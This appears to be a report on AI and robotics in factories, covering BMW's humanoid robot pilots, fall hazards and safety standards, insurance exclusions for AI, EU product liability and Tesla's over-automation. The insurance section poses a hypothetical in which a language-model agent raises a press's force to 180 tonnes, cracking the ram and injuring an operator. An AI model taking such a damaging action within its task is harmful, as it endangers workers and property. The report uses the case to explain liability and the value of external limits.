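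Approval before sale probably isn't the main reason factories use less AI than software companies. US manufacturers face no such general requirement, yet they report using AI at about a third of the rate in the leading sectors. The comparison is imperfect because large machine builders sell similar models on both continents and may design them to European rules. But the EU's new regulation doesn't apply yet, and most of the uses described so far in this report, from reading old machines to drafting control programs, don't by themselves need a notified body.

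Approval requirements can still block particular uses, as happened under one OSHA rule. In 1988 OSHA allowed light curtains to start the stroke of a mechanical press as soon as the operator's hands were clear, which saves the operator from pressing buttons each time. Employers could use this method only if an independent organisation validated the installation. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had applied to do the validation, so employers couldn't legally use the method. AI safety functions in Europe could face the same problem if too few notified bodies are willing and competent to assess them.

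## Humanoid robots at BMW

BMW did not need a notified body's approval to try out a humanoid robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, so the plant shows what limits a new kind of robot when nobody has to certify it first. A humanoid robot has two arms and usually two legs, and its makers hope it can take over jobs designed for people without the factory being rebuilt. BMW's robots came from Figure AI, a Californian company founded in 2022. In 2024, Figure AI's second model, Figure 02, placed sheet-metal parts into fixtures at Spartanburg in a trial that lasted several weeks, according to BMW Group. A much longer deployment followed in 2025, and both companies have published figures on it.

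### Three sheets every 84 seconds

A car body at Spartanburg begins as about 400 pieces of steel, and BMW Group reports that 99% of the welding is automated. But a worker usually still has to take the sheets from a rack and lay them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Conventional industrial robots then weld them and pass them to the main line. Figure 02 took over this loading for some of the sheets in the BMW X3.

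Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives three targets. The robot had 84 seconds for a full cycle, including 37 seconds to load three sheets after the fixture's door opened. It had to place all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift, and to work through the shift without anyone pausing or resetting it.

The robot had two seconds to place each sheet within 5 millimetres of its target. This is harder for a walking robot than for an arm bolted to the floor, which can return to a stored position because its base never moves. If a walking robot stops 20 millimetres too far to the left, its hand is also 20 millimetres off unless the robot detects and corrects the error. Figure developed software for coordinating hands and cameras, and tools for calibrating each robot at the plant.

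Both companies report ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The table shows their totals and the averages that follow from them.

| Reported total | Average |
|---|---|
| More than 1,250 hours of running | 125 ten-hour shifts |
| More than 90,000 sheets loaded | 72 an hour |
| More than 30,000 cars | 3 sheets per car |
| About 1.2 million steps | 40 steps per car |

### What the totals leave out

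The line's target was three sheets every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robot averaged 150 seconds per cycle, or 72 sheets an hour, which was 56% of the target. At the target pace, it would have loaded about 161,000 sheets in the same time.

The average doesn't prove that the robot moved too slowly, because the 1,250 hours may include time it spent waiting for the fixture or a new rack of parts, and slow early weeks may have pulled the average down. A production engineer would want to know how much of the time the robot was available, how fast it worked while running, and how many of its placements were good. The published totals fit both a robot that keeps pace but stands idle 44% of the time, which needs a better-planned workstation, and one that never stops but takes 150 seconds, which needs to work faster.

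The 1,250 hours also cover only part of the deployment, which lasted ten months according to BMW and 11 according to Figure. Running ten hours every weekday, the robots would reach 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, and Figure describes six months of daily running. The remaining months presumably went into testing and practice. Two robots shared the work, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), so neither ran for the full 1,250 hours.

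The robot helped build 30,000 cars, but it handled only three of the roughly 400 pieces in each, or less than 1%. The plant can build 1,450 bodies a day, so 30,000 bodies is about three weeks of output at full capacity.

Figure has published its targets for accuracy and interventions but not the results, although it says it logged every intervention. BMW Group concluded that the pilot had delivered "measurable added value" but did not publish a measurement. Neither company has published how fast a worker loads the same fixture, how many engineers looked after the robots, or what the project cost.

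Figure reports that the forearm failed most often. It has to fit three directions of movement, the motors and the wiring into a narrow space where heat builds up. In Figure 02, a small circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, through cables that bent whenever the wrist moved. For the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and the moving cables, and each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer. Figure describes the hardware failures as minimal but gives no count, so a buyer can't estimate how often the robot would need repair.

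BMW chose the body shop for the pilot because automation there was already advanced and the staff were used to new technology. Driverless vehicles already brought nearly all the material to the line. BMW found the move from laboratory to production quicker than expected, but it stresses that the IT, occupational safety, production and logistics departments had to take part early. A plant with paper records and a forty-year-old press would need more preparation.

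### One robot or a fleet

Figure's early claims overstated what its robots were doing. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at any time, and that it practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours. Figure moved to live production some time in March, still with one robot doing one task.

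At the end of March Adcock posted a video of one robot loading parts while a second stood idle beside it. Neither Adcock nor Figure answered Del Rey's questions. By the end of the year the robots had done months of production work, so the partnership was more than a publicity exercise. But "end-to-end" was never an accurate description of a robot that carried three sheets from a rack to a fixture.

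### From camera images to movements

Figure 03 started a different job at Spartanburg in June 2026. Torka describes it in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* as sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them into the slots of a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the workers who fit the parts.

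A conventional robot that repeats stored movements would struggle here because the parts lie differently in every container. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* adds that the containers may have shifted in transit. Figure 03 therefore uses Helix 02, Figure's vision-language-action model. This type of neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

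Suppose the instruction is "put the bracket into slot 4". The model divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch and each word of the instruction into a list of numbers. A large network, trained on huge collections of pictures and text, works out which patches show the bracket and which show the slot. A second, smaller network combines this result with the latest images and the current angles of the robot's joints to calculate where each joint should be a few thousandths of a second later. The motors move the joints, the cameras take new pictures, and the calculation starts again.

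In Figure's design, the large network interprets the scene several times a second, the smaller one sets joint positions about 200 times a second, and a third keeps the robot upright about 1,000 times a second. This avoids the timing problem that keeps language models out of a PLC's scan. The large network never has to meet a deadline of a few milliseconds, because the faster ones keep using its last result.

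Developers train such a model mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely while the computer records the images, the joint positions and the operator's next movement. Training adjusts the network until it predicts that movement. If operators moved the hand 12 millimetres to the left whenever the bracket lay 12 millimetres to the left, the network learns to do the same without anyone writing a rule for it.

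A robot trained by imitation can make a small error that puts it in a situation its training didn't cover. If the hand closes slightly off-centre, the bracket may hang from one corner, and few operators will have recorded what to do next. The network's next movement is then less reliable and can make the position worse. Developers therefore record recoveries as well, or let the network practise in a simulator. Simulated practice works well for walking, because engineers know the robot's weight and dimensions, but it is harder for handling a thin metal part that bends and slips.

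Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that neither fixed automation nor an ordinary robot arm could do the job, because it also requires stepping sideways and pulling a heavy cart. An arm with a camera and a similar model could probably handle much of the sorting, and a driverless vehicle could move the cart. The argument for a humanoid is that one machine does both tasks and could later do other work.

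Figure calls the new work a demonstration, and neither company has published how quickly or accurately the robot does it. Accuracy matters more here than in the body shop, where a sheet dropped beside the welding fixture stops the loading and somebody notices. If the robot skips a slot in the trolley, every later part is one place out of order, and a worker may discover this only while fitting the wrong part to a car.

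### Why 99% is not enough

At 72 parts an hour, a robot handles 576 parts in eight hours, so even a 99% success rate would mean about six failures.

| Success per part | Failures in eight hours | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58 | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 6 | 83 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 139 hours |

If a worker needs five minutes to clear each failure, a robot with a 99% success rate loses about half an hour per shift. At 90%, it stops for five minutes after every eight minutes of work, so one worker could look after two or three such robots at most. Each stop also holds up the line behind the robot for more than three of Spartanburg's 84-second cycles.

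A robot that detects a missed bracket and picks it up again loses only a few seconds and avoids a stoppage. If it recovered by itself from nine failures in ten, a 99% success rate would lead to about one stoppage every two shifts instead of six per shift.

Figure's targets of a 99% success rate and zero interventions depend on this kind of recovery. At the required pace, a ten-hour shift has 429 cycles. With a success rate of 99% per cycle, about four would fail, and only about one shift in 75 would have no failures. To meet both targets, the robot would have to correct nearly all of its mistakes without help.

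Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, is one of the few companies to have published a success rate from a car plant. In early 2026 it reported that its humanoid robots had fitted nuts in its own factory for three hours without human control. They kept to the line's 76-second cycle and fitted the nuts on both sides correctly in 90.2% of cycles. That is about one failed cycle every 13 minutes, which is not reliable enough for the line.

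Proving a higher success rate takes time. Figure 02 completed 30,000 cycles in its whole deployment. By the rule of three, that many cycles without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

### Leipzig, Georgia and the Chinese plants

BMW's first European pilot, at its Leipzig plant, uses a robot from a different maker, the measurement technology company Hexagon. The robot, AEON, has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels, and staff can swap its hands for grippers or scanning tools. BMW assessed it on paper, then in the laboratory, then in a short trial at the plant in December 2025.

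The Leipzig pilot began in June 2026. dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) says it covers battery assembly and component production. According to Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), however, the AEON robot was still learning battery assembly in a separate training area, and the work was due to move into the factory later. Hexagon planned to have the robot in production by the end of 2026. The company has not published output figures, so the project so far shows only that BMW puts a robot through several stages before regular use.

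Toyota has been similarly careful in Canada, where it evaluated its robots for a year before one went live on the line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Revealing Humanoid Robots*. The robots come from the American company Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit has the longest commercial record. Digit has carried containers in a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 and had moved more than 100,000 by November 2025. That is fewer than 300 per working day over roughly 17 months. Agility has not published how many hours its robots worked to reach that total, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate per robot.

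Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use the company's Atlas robot at its car plant in Georgia from 2028. Even with its own robot maker and factories, Hyundai expects to need two years before the first regular use. Atlas will start with sequencing, the same task as Figure 03, and Hyundai wants it to move on to assembling components by 2030.

Chinese carmakers have tried more humanoids than anyone else, many of them from UBTech, a manufacturer in Shenzhen. UBTech has been unusually frank about productivity, saying in early 2026 that its latest factory model was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It hopes to reach 80% in 2027. The low figure is more believable because UBTech sells the robots and has a reason to make them look productive.

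Figure 02 worked at 56% of the required pace, which is close to UBTech's range, though the two numbers measure different things. A robot at half a worker's speed could still pay for itself if it ran two shifts with little supervision, but how much supervision it needs depends on how often it stops.

### Cutting the power makes it fall

Cutting the power puts the press in a safe state. It does the same for an ordinary robot arm, because the brakes in its joints lock when they lose power. IEC 60204-1, the electrical safety standard for machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop.

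| Stop category | What happens | Fixed arm | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The brakes hold it | It falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The brakes hold it | Safe only if it sits or kneels first |
| 2 | The machine stops and the power stays on | It holds its position | It has to keep balancing |

An emergency stop button must trigger category 0 or 1. On a humanoid, the simplest version of that button creates a new hazard.

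The size of the hazard follows from basic mechanics. Treat the robot as a stiff pole 1.7 metres tall that tips over at its feet. If it leans by three degrees when the power goes, it hits the floor after about 1.4 seconds. Its head lands at a speed of

√(3 × 9.81 m/s² × 1.7 m) ≈ 7 m/s,

or about 25 kilometres an hour. Figure 02 weighs about 70 kilograms. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and fall less far, but the direction would be harder to predict, and it might be holding a sheet of steel.

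People therefore have to stay at least 1.7 metres away in every direction, plus the length of whatever the robot carries. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers another 2.2 metres while it falls. A scanner would have to cut the power when a person is still almost four metres away, which is too far for a robot meant to work beside people.

The alternative is to keep the robot standing, or have it kneel before the power goes off. Both need the battery, joint motors, balance sensors and balance software to work when something has already gone wrong. The balance system then becomes part of the safety function, so engineers have to show how reliable it is. If it is a trained neural network, they face the same problem as with the camera above the press, and a simple certified device can't take over because it could only switch off the power.

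A robot can also avoid the problem with a base wide enough to stay upright without power. Wheels alone aren't enough if the robot has to balance on them. Otherwise, the plant can close off the area, as Agility's customers have done with Digit. That protects people well but removes part of the reason for buying a robot that can work wherever people work.

### Standards for a robot that balances

ISO rewrote the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the installation around it. The new edition describes the requirements for each safety function in more detail than the 2011 edition. It also includes the limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person, which ISO had previously published separately, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The American robotics industry association adopted both parts as R15.06-2025.

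Both versions of ISO 10218 were written for robots that stay in place when the power goes off. They don't include a balance test, a safety distance for falls or a safe state for a robot that can't simply stop. R15.08, the American standard for mobile robots, doesn't fill the gap because it was written with stable wheeled vehicles in mind. A humanoid's maker can still follow ISO 10218 for the arms, but has to show that the legs are safe through its own risk assessment.

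ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It reached the working draft stage in 2025, when experts are still settling the content. A committee draft, a vote by the national standards bodies and final approval come after that, and an ISO standard typically takes about three years from start to publication. BMW and Toyota therefore had no finished standard for balancing robots that they could write into their contracts.

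China has taken a broader approach. In early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots and what Chinese officials call embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a body. Its six parts cover basic terms, computing, limbs, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is mostly a plan for which standards to write, so specific requirements, such as how far a robot that might fall must be from a walkway, will come in the individual standards. A single plan could still help Chinese makers agree on test methods early, while dozens of companies are selling competing designs.

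### The safety engineer's lawsuit

Without a specific standard, a buyer depends heavily on the maker's own safety work. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, challenged the company's safety work when he sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, and that it had earlier dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

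Gruendel says he warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could* (Ngo, 2025). The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the complaint, reports that the force tests involved Figure 02, the model used at BMW.

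Figure denies the claims. According to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case in court. The newsletter covered the case within days of the filing, before any ruling, and Gruendel's claims remain allegations.

Even if the force figures are right, they don't show that anyone at Spartanburg was in danger. Many ordinary industrial robots can kill a person, and factories use them safely because people can't reach them while they move. Del Rey reported that Figure 02 placed its sheets in a contained work cell, where another robot did the welding. The force would matter much more in a factory aisle that the robot shares with people, or in a home, where the lawsuit says Figure was in a hurry to put its robots.

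## Insurance and liability for AI in a plant

When a machine breaks or injures someone, an insurer often pays, so insurers influence what a factory is willing to install. CSIS, a Washington think tank, goes further in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), calling insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States. A hypothetical accident on the hydraulic press shows which policies are involved.

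The American owner lets an AI agent built on a language model adjust the pressing force. The agent reads complaints about badly formed parts and raises the force from 120 tonnes to 180. The die breaks, the ram cracks, and a fragment gets past the guard and injures the operator's arm. Production stops for a week.

| Loss | Cost | Policy that normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Broken die and cracked ram | $150,000 | Property insurance with machinery breakdown cover |
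| A week without production | $200,000 | Business interruption cover, usually part of the property policy |
| The operator's treatment and wages | $100,000 | Workers' compensation |
| Injury to a visitor, or to a customer who used a bad part | None this time | General liability and product liability |
| Lost data or a network attack | None this time | Cyber insurance |

### The broken press and the lost week

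Ordinary property insurance usually excludes mechanical breakdown, so factories buy that cover as an addition. *Equipment Breakdown Coverage* (2015), a policy wording from the American machinery insurer Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), covers damage that results from an "accident", such as a mechanical breakdown. A programming error or a miscalibration is not an accident, but if one leads to an accident, HSB pays for the resulting damage. If an AI agent wrongly set a press to 180 tonnes and cracked its ram, the policy should cover the ram, though it would pay nothing for the bad setting alone. The same would apply if a technician had chosen the setting. The wording expressly includes equipment that uses newly commercialised technology.

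Coverage for the die is less certain. Covered equipment has to use or transmit energy, or work under pressure, and a die is a shaped block of steel. If the die alone had broken, the insurer could argue that no covered equipment was damaged.

Other clauses affect plants that add AI to old machines. If a new gateway is incompatible with the PLC and stops it from working within 30 days of installation, the owner pays for the PLC. The wording also doesn't cover vehicles, which include any machine that moves under its own power. So a welding arm bolted to the floor is insured, but a walking robot such as Figure 02 probably isn't.

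Business interruption cover replaces income lost while physical damage is repaired. If the repair takes three days and staff spend four more finding out why the agent raised the force, the insurer may refuse to pay for those four days. If the agent had instead caused a week of bad parts without breaking anything, this cover would pay nothing.

If the policy used London market wording, the insurer might not even pay to repair the ram. *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (Seaman, 2020) reproduces two clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association issued in 2019, after a British regulator told insurers to state whether they covered cyber losses. Both exclude any loss that a "cyber incident" causes, even indirectly. The term includes an error in operating a computer system, and a microcontroller counts as a computer system. The cracked ram would therefore be uninsured under either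 clause. LMA5400 restores cover for a fire or explosion that follows from such an error, but LMA5401 does not. If the extra force had also burst a hose and the oil had caught fire, a policy with LMA5400 would cover the fire damage.

These clauses don't mention AI, and they would also affect an engineer who typed the wrong force into the operator screen. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) still lists both for engineering risks. The insurance broker Lockton writes in *Cyber Property Damage* that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, and that LMA5400 also removes the related business interruption and machinery breakdown cover.

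Cyber insurance wouldn't necessarily fill gaps in a plant's other coverage, because it usually excludes physical damage and injury. If an AI failure breaks a press, the property insurer could class the damage as a cyber loss while the cyber insurer classes it as a physical one. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that lost income from an AI failure may fall under either policy, so the owner may have to dispute the claim with both insurers.

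### The injured operator

Workers' compensation pays for an injured operator's treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. State law sets the benefits, so the insurer can't remove them on the grounds that an AI was involved. In return, the operator generally can't sue the employer.

The operator can sue other companies, such as the integrator that connected the agent or the firm that supplied it, and their product liability insurance would normally cover the claim. The factory's general liability policy usually excludes injuries to employees, but it could apply if the fragment had hit a visiting contractor instead.

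The owner could also try to recover the $450,000 from the AI supplier. CSIS reports that AI vendors typically cap their liability at the last 12 months' fees and don't guarantee performance. If the agent costs $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000, or about a twentieth of the loss.

### Which systems the AI exclusions reach

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), most liability policies did not mention AI until 2025, a situation coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American policy forms, published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 removes the cover integrators rely on, for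 injury and property damage caused by a company's products and finished work.

All three apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. The definition depends on what a system can do, so the exclusion applies to an agent built on a language model, which can write text, even though its only relevant output in the accident was the number 180.

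| System | Does the exclusion reach it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PLC program | No, because nobody trained it on data |
| PLC program that a language model drafted | Possibly, because the loss may arise out of the model |
| Camera that labels parts good or bad | Arguable |
| Trained controller like the one at Yokkaichi | Arguable |
| Language-model agent that changes settings | Yes |

In arguable cases, an insurer would call a valve setting a "response" to the plant's measurements. The owner would reply that the word "generative" and the listed examples refer to material such as text and pictures. American courts generally read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, so the owner would have a fair chance. But there was still no leading court case in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

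The phrase "arising out of" may broaden the exclusion more than the definition does. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) quotes an insurance researcher who warns that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for a single estimate. By the same reasoning, an integrator that lets a language model draft forty lines of a press program could have a claim denied under the exclusion years later, even if engineers tested every line. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports an objection from a manager at the broker Marsh that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. A loss at the press, for example, might also involve a die that was already cracked and an alarm that someone ignored.

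The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It isn't limited to generative systems, so it would apply to the camera and the trained controller. However, Berkley intended it for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees of benefit plans. It wouldn't affect a general liability claim for an injury, but it could leave an engineering firm uninsured for a faulty design.

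### Filings and regulators

American insurers file new policy wordings with state regulators. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 filing records for generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

These are records of filings, not policies, so a headline such as *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) goes beyond the data. An insurer that files one form in 40 states produces 40 records and may never attach that form to a factory's policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission but told regulators it had no current plans to use it. In July, a Verisk manager who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

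State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, according to CSIS, which relies on reporting by The Information. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), from the regulators' association, the NAIC, concentrates on insurers' own use of AI in pricing and claims. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

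### Insuring how well an AI performs

A few insurers sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised. The German reinsurer Munich Re, which also owns HSB, has done so since 2018 under the name aiSure. Because there is little claims history to go on, the insurer can test the AI itself.

Suppose a supplier guarantees that its inspection camera will miss no more than 2% of a press's cracked parts in any quarter, and an insurer agrees to pay $50,000 if it misses more. The insurer first tests the camera on 2,000 cracked parts, and it misses 30, or 1.5%. In a quarter with 1,000 cracked parts, the camera would miss 15 on average. But because of random variation and uncertainty in the test result, it would have about a one in eight chance of missing more than the 20 the guarantee allows. The expected payout is therefore about $6,000 a quarter, and the insurer adds its costs and profit to set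 the premium. If the supplier guaranteed 3% instead, the chance of a payout would fall well below 1%.

This method works for frequent errors that cost little. It can't price the risk that a camera fails to detect a worker's hand because, as with certification, nobody can run enough hours of testing to estimate it. The calculation is also valid only if future parts resemble the tested ones, so the insurer needs to know when the plant changes its steel or the supplier changes the AI model.

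According to CSIS, Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it first evaluated. Specialist AI policies usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be more than enough for the press but not for a carmaker's recall.

### Insurers' engineers

Industrial insurers have long influenced what plants install. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, couldn't get a lower premium for making his mill safer from fire, so he and other mill owners founded their own insurer. It grew into the company now called FM, which publishes engineering standards for preventing losses, sends engineers to the plants it insures and certifies products such as sprinklers. Oil that sprays from a burst hose on hydraulic equipment like the press can catch fire, so FM recommends less flammable fluids and automatic shut-off.

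Such recommendations aren't legally binding, but an owner who ignores them may get a higher premium or a larger deductible. HSB, founded in 1866 after a series of boiler explosions, has a more formal role because many American states require regular boiler inspections and accept those done by an insurer's qualified inspectors.

An insurer's engineer who learned about the agent would probably ask how much force it can command and want something outside the agent to enforce that limit. A few lines in the PLC that reject any command above 130 tonnes would have prevented the accident, and would let the insurer judge the press without understanding the language model.

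CSIS considers it a central problem that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on this. Site visits help because an engineer on the factory floor can find out, but a small workshop may never get one.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

In Europe, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will make it easier for an injured operator to claim against the AI supplier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, under which claims against the builder of a 1998 press have long expired.

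The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the machine or in the cloud. If a defect injures someone, the maker is liable even if it was not at fault, and a court deciding whether the agent was defective must consider the agent's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker remains responsible for updates under its control. If a new version of the agent confuses tonnes with another unit, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the original version was sound. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

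The operator still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive eases this in several ways:

- If the operator presents a plausible claim, a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, which gives the requirements of European machinery law a second use.
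- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the operator may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The supplier can rebut each presumption. It can't use its 12-month fee cap against the operator, because a contract can't limit this liability towards an injured person.

The factory owner gains much less because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The owner can't use it to recover the cost of the die or the lost week. If the owner's staff substantially modified the press when they connected the agent, the owner may count as its manufacturer. Whether the operator could then sue depends on national law, since some countries' accident insurance schemes protect employers from such claims.

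### Whether insurers hold factories back

There is little evidence that insurers slow AI in factories. It is hard to find documented cases of a plant being refused cover, charged more or made to drop a project because of AI. CSIS bases its argument on filings, surveys and lawsuits, and the losses it lists involve chatbots, deepfakes and copyright. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

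The exclusions are the best-documented change, but they came too late to explain why manufacturers lag in using AI. Manufacturers already trailed in the survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, when insurers had only just begun to use the ISO forms. The exclusions also apply to software and professional firms, which use AI far more. Insurance wasn't among the main reasons plants gave in 2021 for not using AI.

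CSIS also reproduces a matrix from the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the problem for a factory, because an owner wouldn't expect, for example, an employment disputes policy to pay for a broken press. Liability insurance still covers some AI risks, including injury and property damage from defective AI, at least where the insurer hasn't attached an exclusion.

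Insurers' documented conditions for covering AI are milder than refusing cover. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI before offering cover. In a Geneva Association survey, more than two thirds of managers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative-AI cover, but this does not show what insurers charge.

Insurers could have more effect from 2027, as policies come up for renewal, and small integrators are the most exposed. A carmaker can absorb the cost of a cracked ram, but an integrator can lose work without insurance, because customers routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they have it. An integrator whose product liability policy contains the CG 35 08 exclusion may have to turn down work on AI agents or find a specialist policy to cover it. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone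 policy of this kind for contractors among those filed with state regulators.

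## Factories built for automation from the start

An owner who adds AI to the hydraulic press has to work around a missing program file, a wrong I/O list and a builder that has gone out of business. A company that installs a new production line has none of these problems, because it chooses every machine, names every signal and can design the product to suit the robots. If old equipment were the main reason factories lag behind software, new lines should be easy to automate. Tesla's Model 3 line started up in 2017 and Xiaomi's Beijing phone factory in 2024, with very different results.

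### Tesla's Model 3 line

Car plants have long used robots for stamping, welding and painting, but automate much less of final assembly, where workers fit the seats, wiring and powertrain into a painted body. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein, quoted in Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla*, estimated that a regular plant automates less than 5% of final assembly. Tesla wanted robots to do much of this work too. Tesla (2017) promised shareholders a process "vastly more automated" than that of almost any other car, and expected to make 5,000 cars a week by late March 2018.

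| Quarter | Model 3 cars | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | 222 (delivered) | 17 |
| October to December 2017 | 2,425 | 187 |
| January to March 2018 | 9,766 | 751 |
| April to June 2018 | about 28,600 | 2,200 |

The battery module line at Tesla's factory in Nevada caused the first long delay. Suppliers had built key parts of two of its four zones, which Tesla had to take over and redesign. Elsewhere, robots couldn't handle the parts. On the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Elon Musk described a robot that used cameras to place soft fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. It often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, which kept stopping the line. According to Morris (2018), in *The Agility, Persistence, and Pain Behind Tesla’s Model 3 Manufacturing Turnaround*, robots were also bad at bolting down seats and connecting their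 wiring, so people took over both tasks while robots kept lifting the seats into the car.

A steel door panel has nearly the same shape every time, so a robot can repeat a stored movement, but a mat folds and a cable hangs differently in each car. Robots with today's vision models would probably handle both better than Tesla's did in 2018. But eliminating the mats was cheaper, and Tesla stopped fitting them after it tested a car without them and measured no change in cabin noise.

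Tesla's main assembly line had a different problem. Tesla (2018) reported that hundreds of robotic lifters brought parts to the cars, and that they broke down too often. Suppose there were 300 lifters, each worked 99.9% of the time, and any stoppage halted the line. The line would then run

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

of the time. If each lifter worked 99.5% of the time, which still sounds reliable, the line would run only 22% of the time. Real lines keep some spare parts between stations, which softens the effect, but a densely automated line has little room for them.

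In spring 2018 Tesla removed some of the automation. It scrapped what Musk called a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts", and on 13 April he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" (Fortune, 2018). Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had switched parts of the battery module line and two assembly steps to manual or semi-automated work. It also built another assembly line under a large awning, laid out like the lines for its older models. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week around the end of June, about three months late.

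Besides removing robots, Tesla improved its software, added equipment and had line workers on shifts of 10 to 12 hours, so the output figures can't be used to work out how much each change contributed. Comparing the two assembly lines is more informative. Tesla reported that the simple line matched the automated one in quality and roughly in cost. General assembly, excluding parts, made up only about 3% of the car's cost, so there was little to save by automating it.

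Tesla kept most of its robots, including those that weld the body and join the battery pack to it, and described the cutbacks as temporary. Other carmakers had made similar mistakes. CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) reports that Toyota automated too quickly in the late 1970s, and that General Motors lost billions in the 1980s while its chief executive wanted a "lights-out" factory, one that runs without people and so needs no lighting.

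### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi's factory in the Changping district of Beijing cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and can make 10 million phones a year, according to *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024). Two journalists have described visits there in 2026. The table uses figures from Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, and its last row assumes that all the workers are on duty at the same time.

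| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Workers | 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Labour per phone | 90 minutes | 22 minutes |

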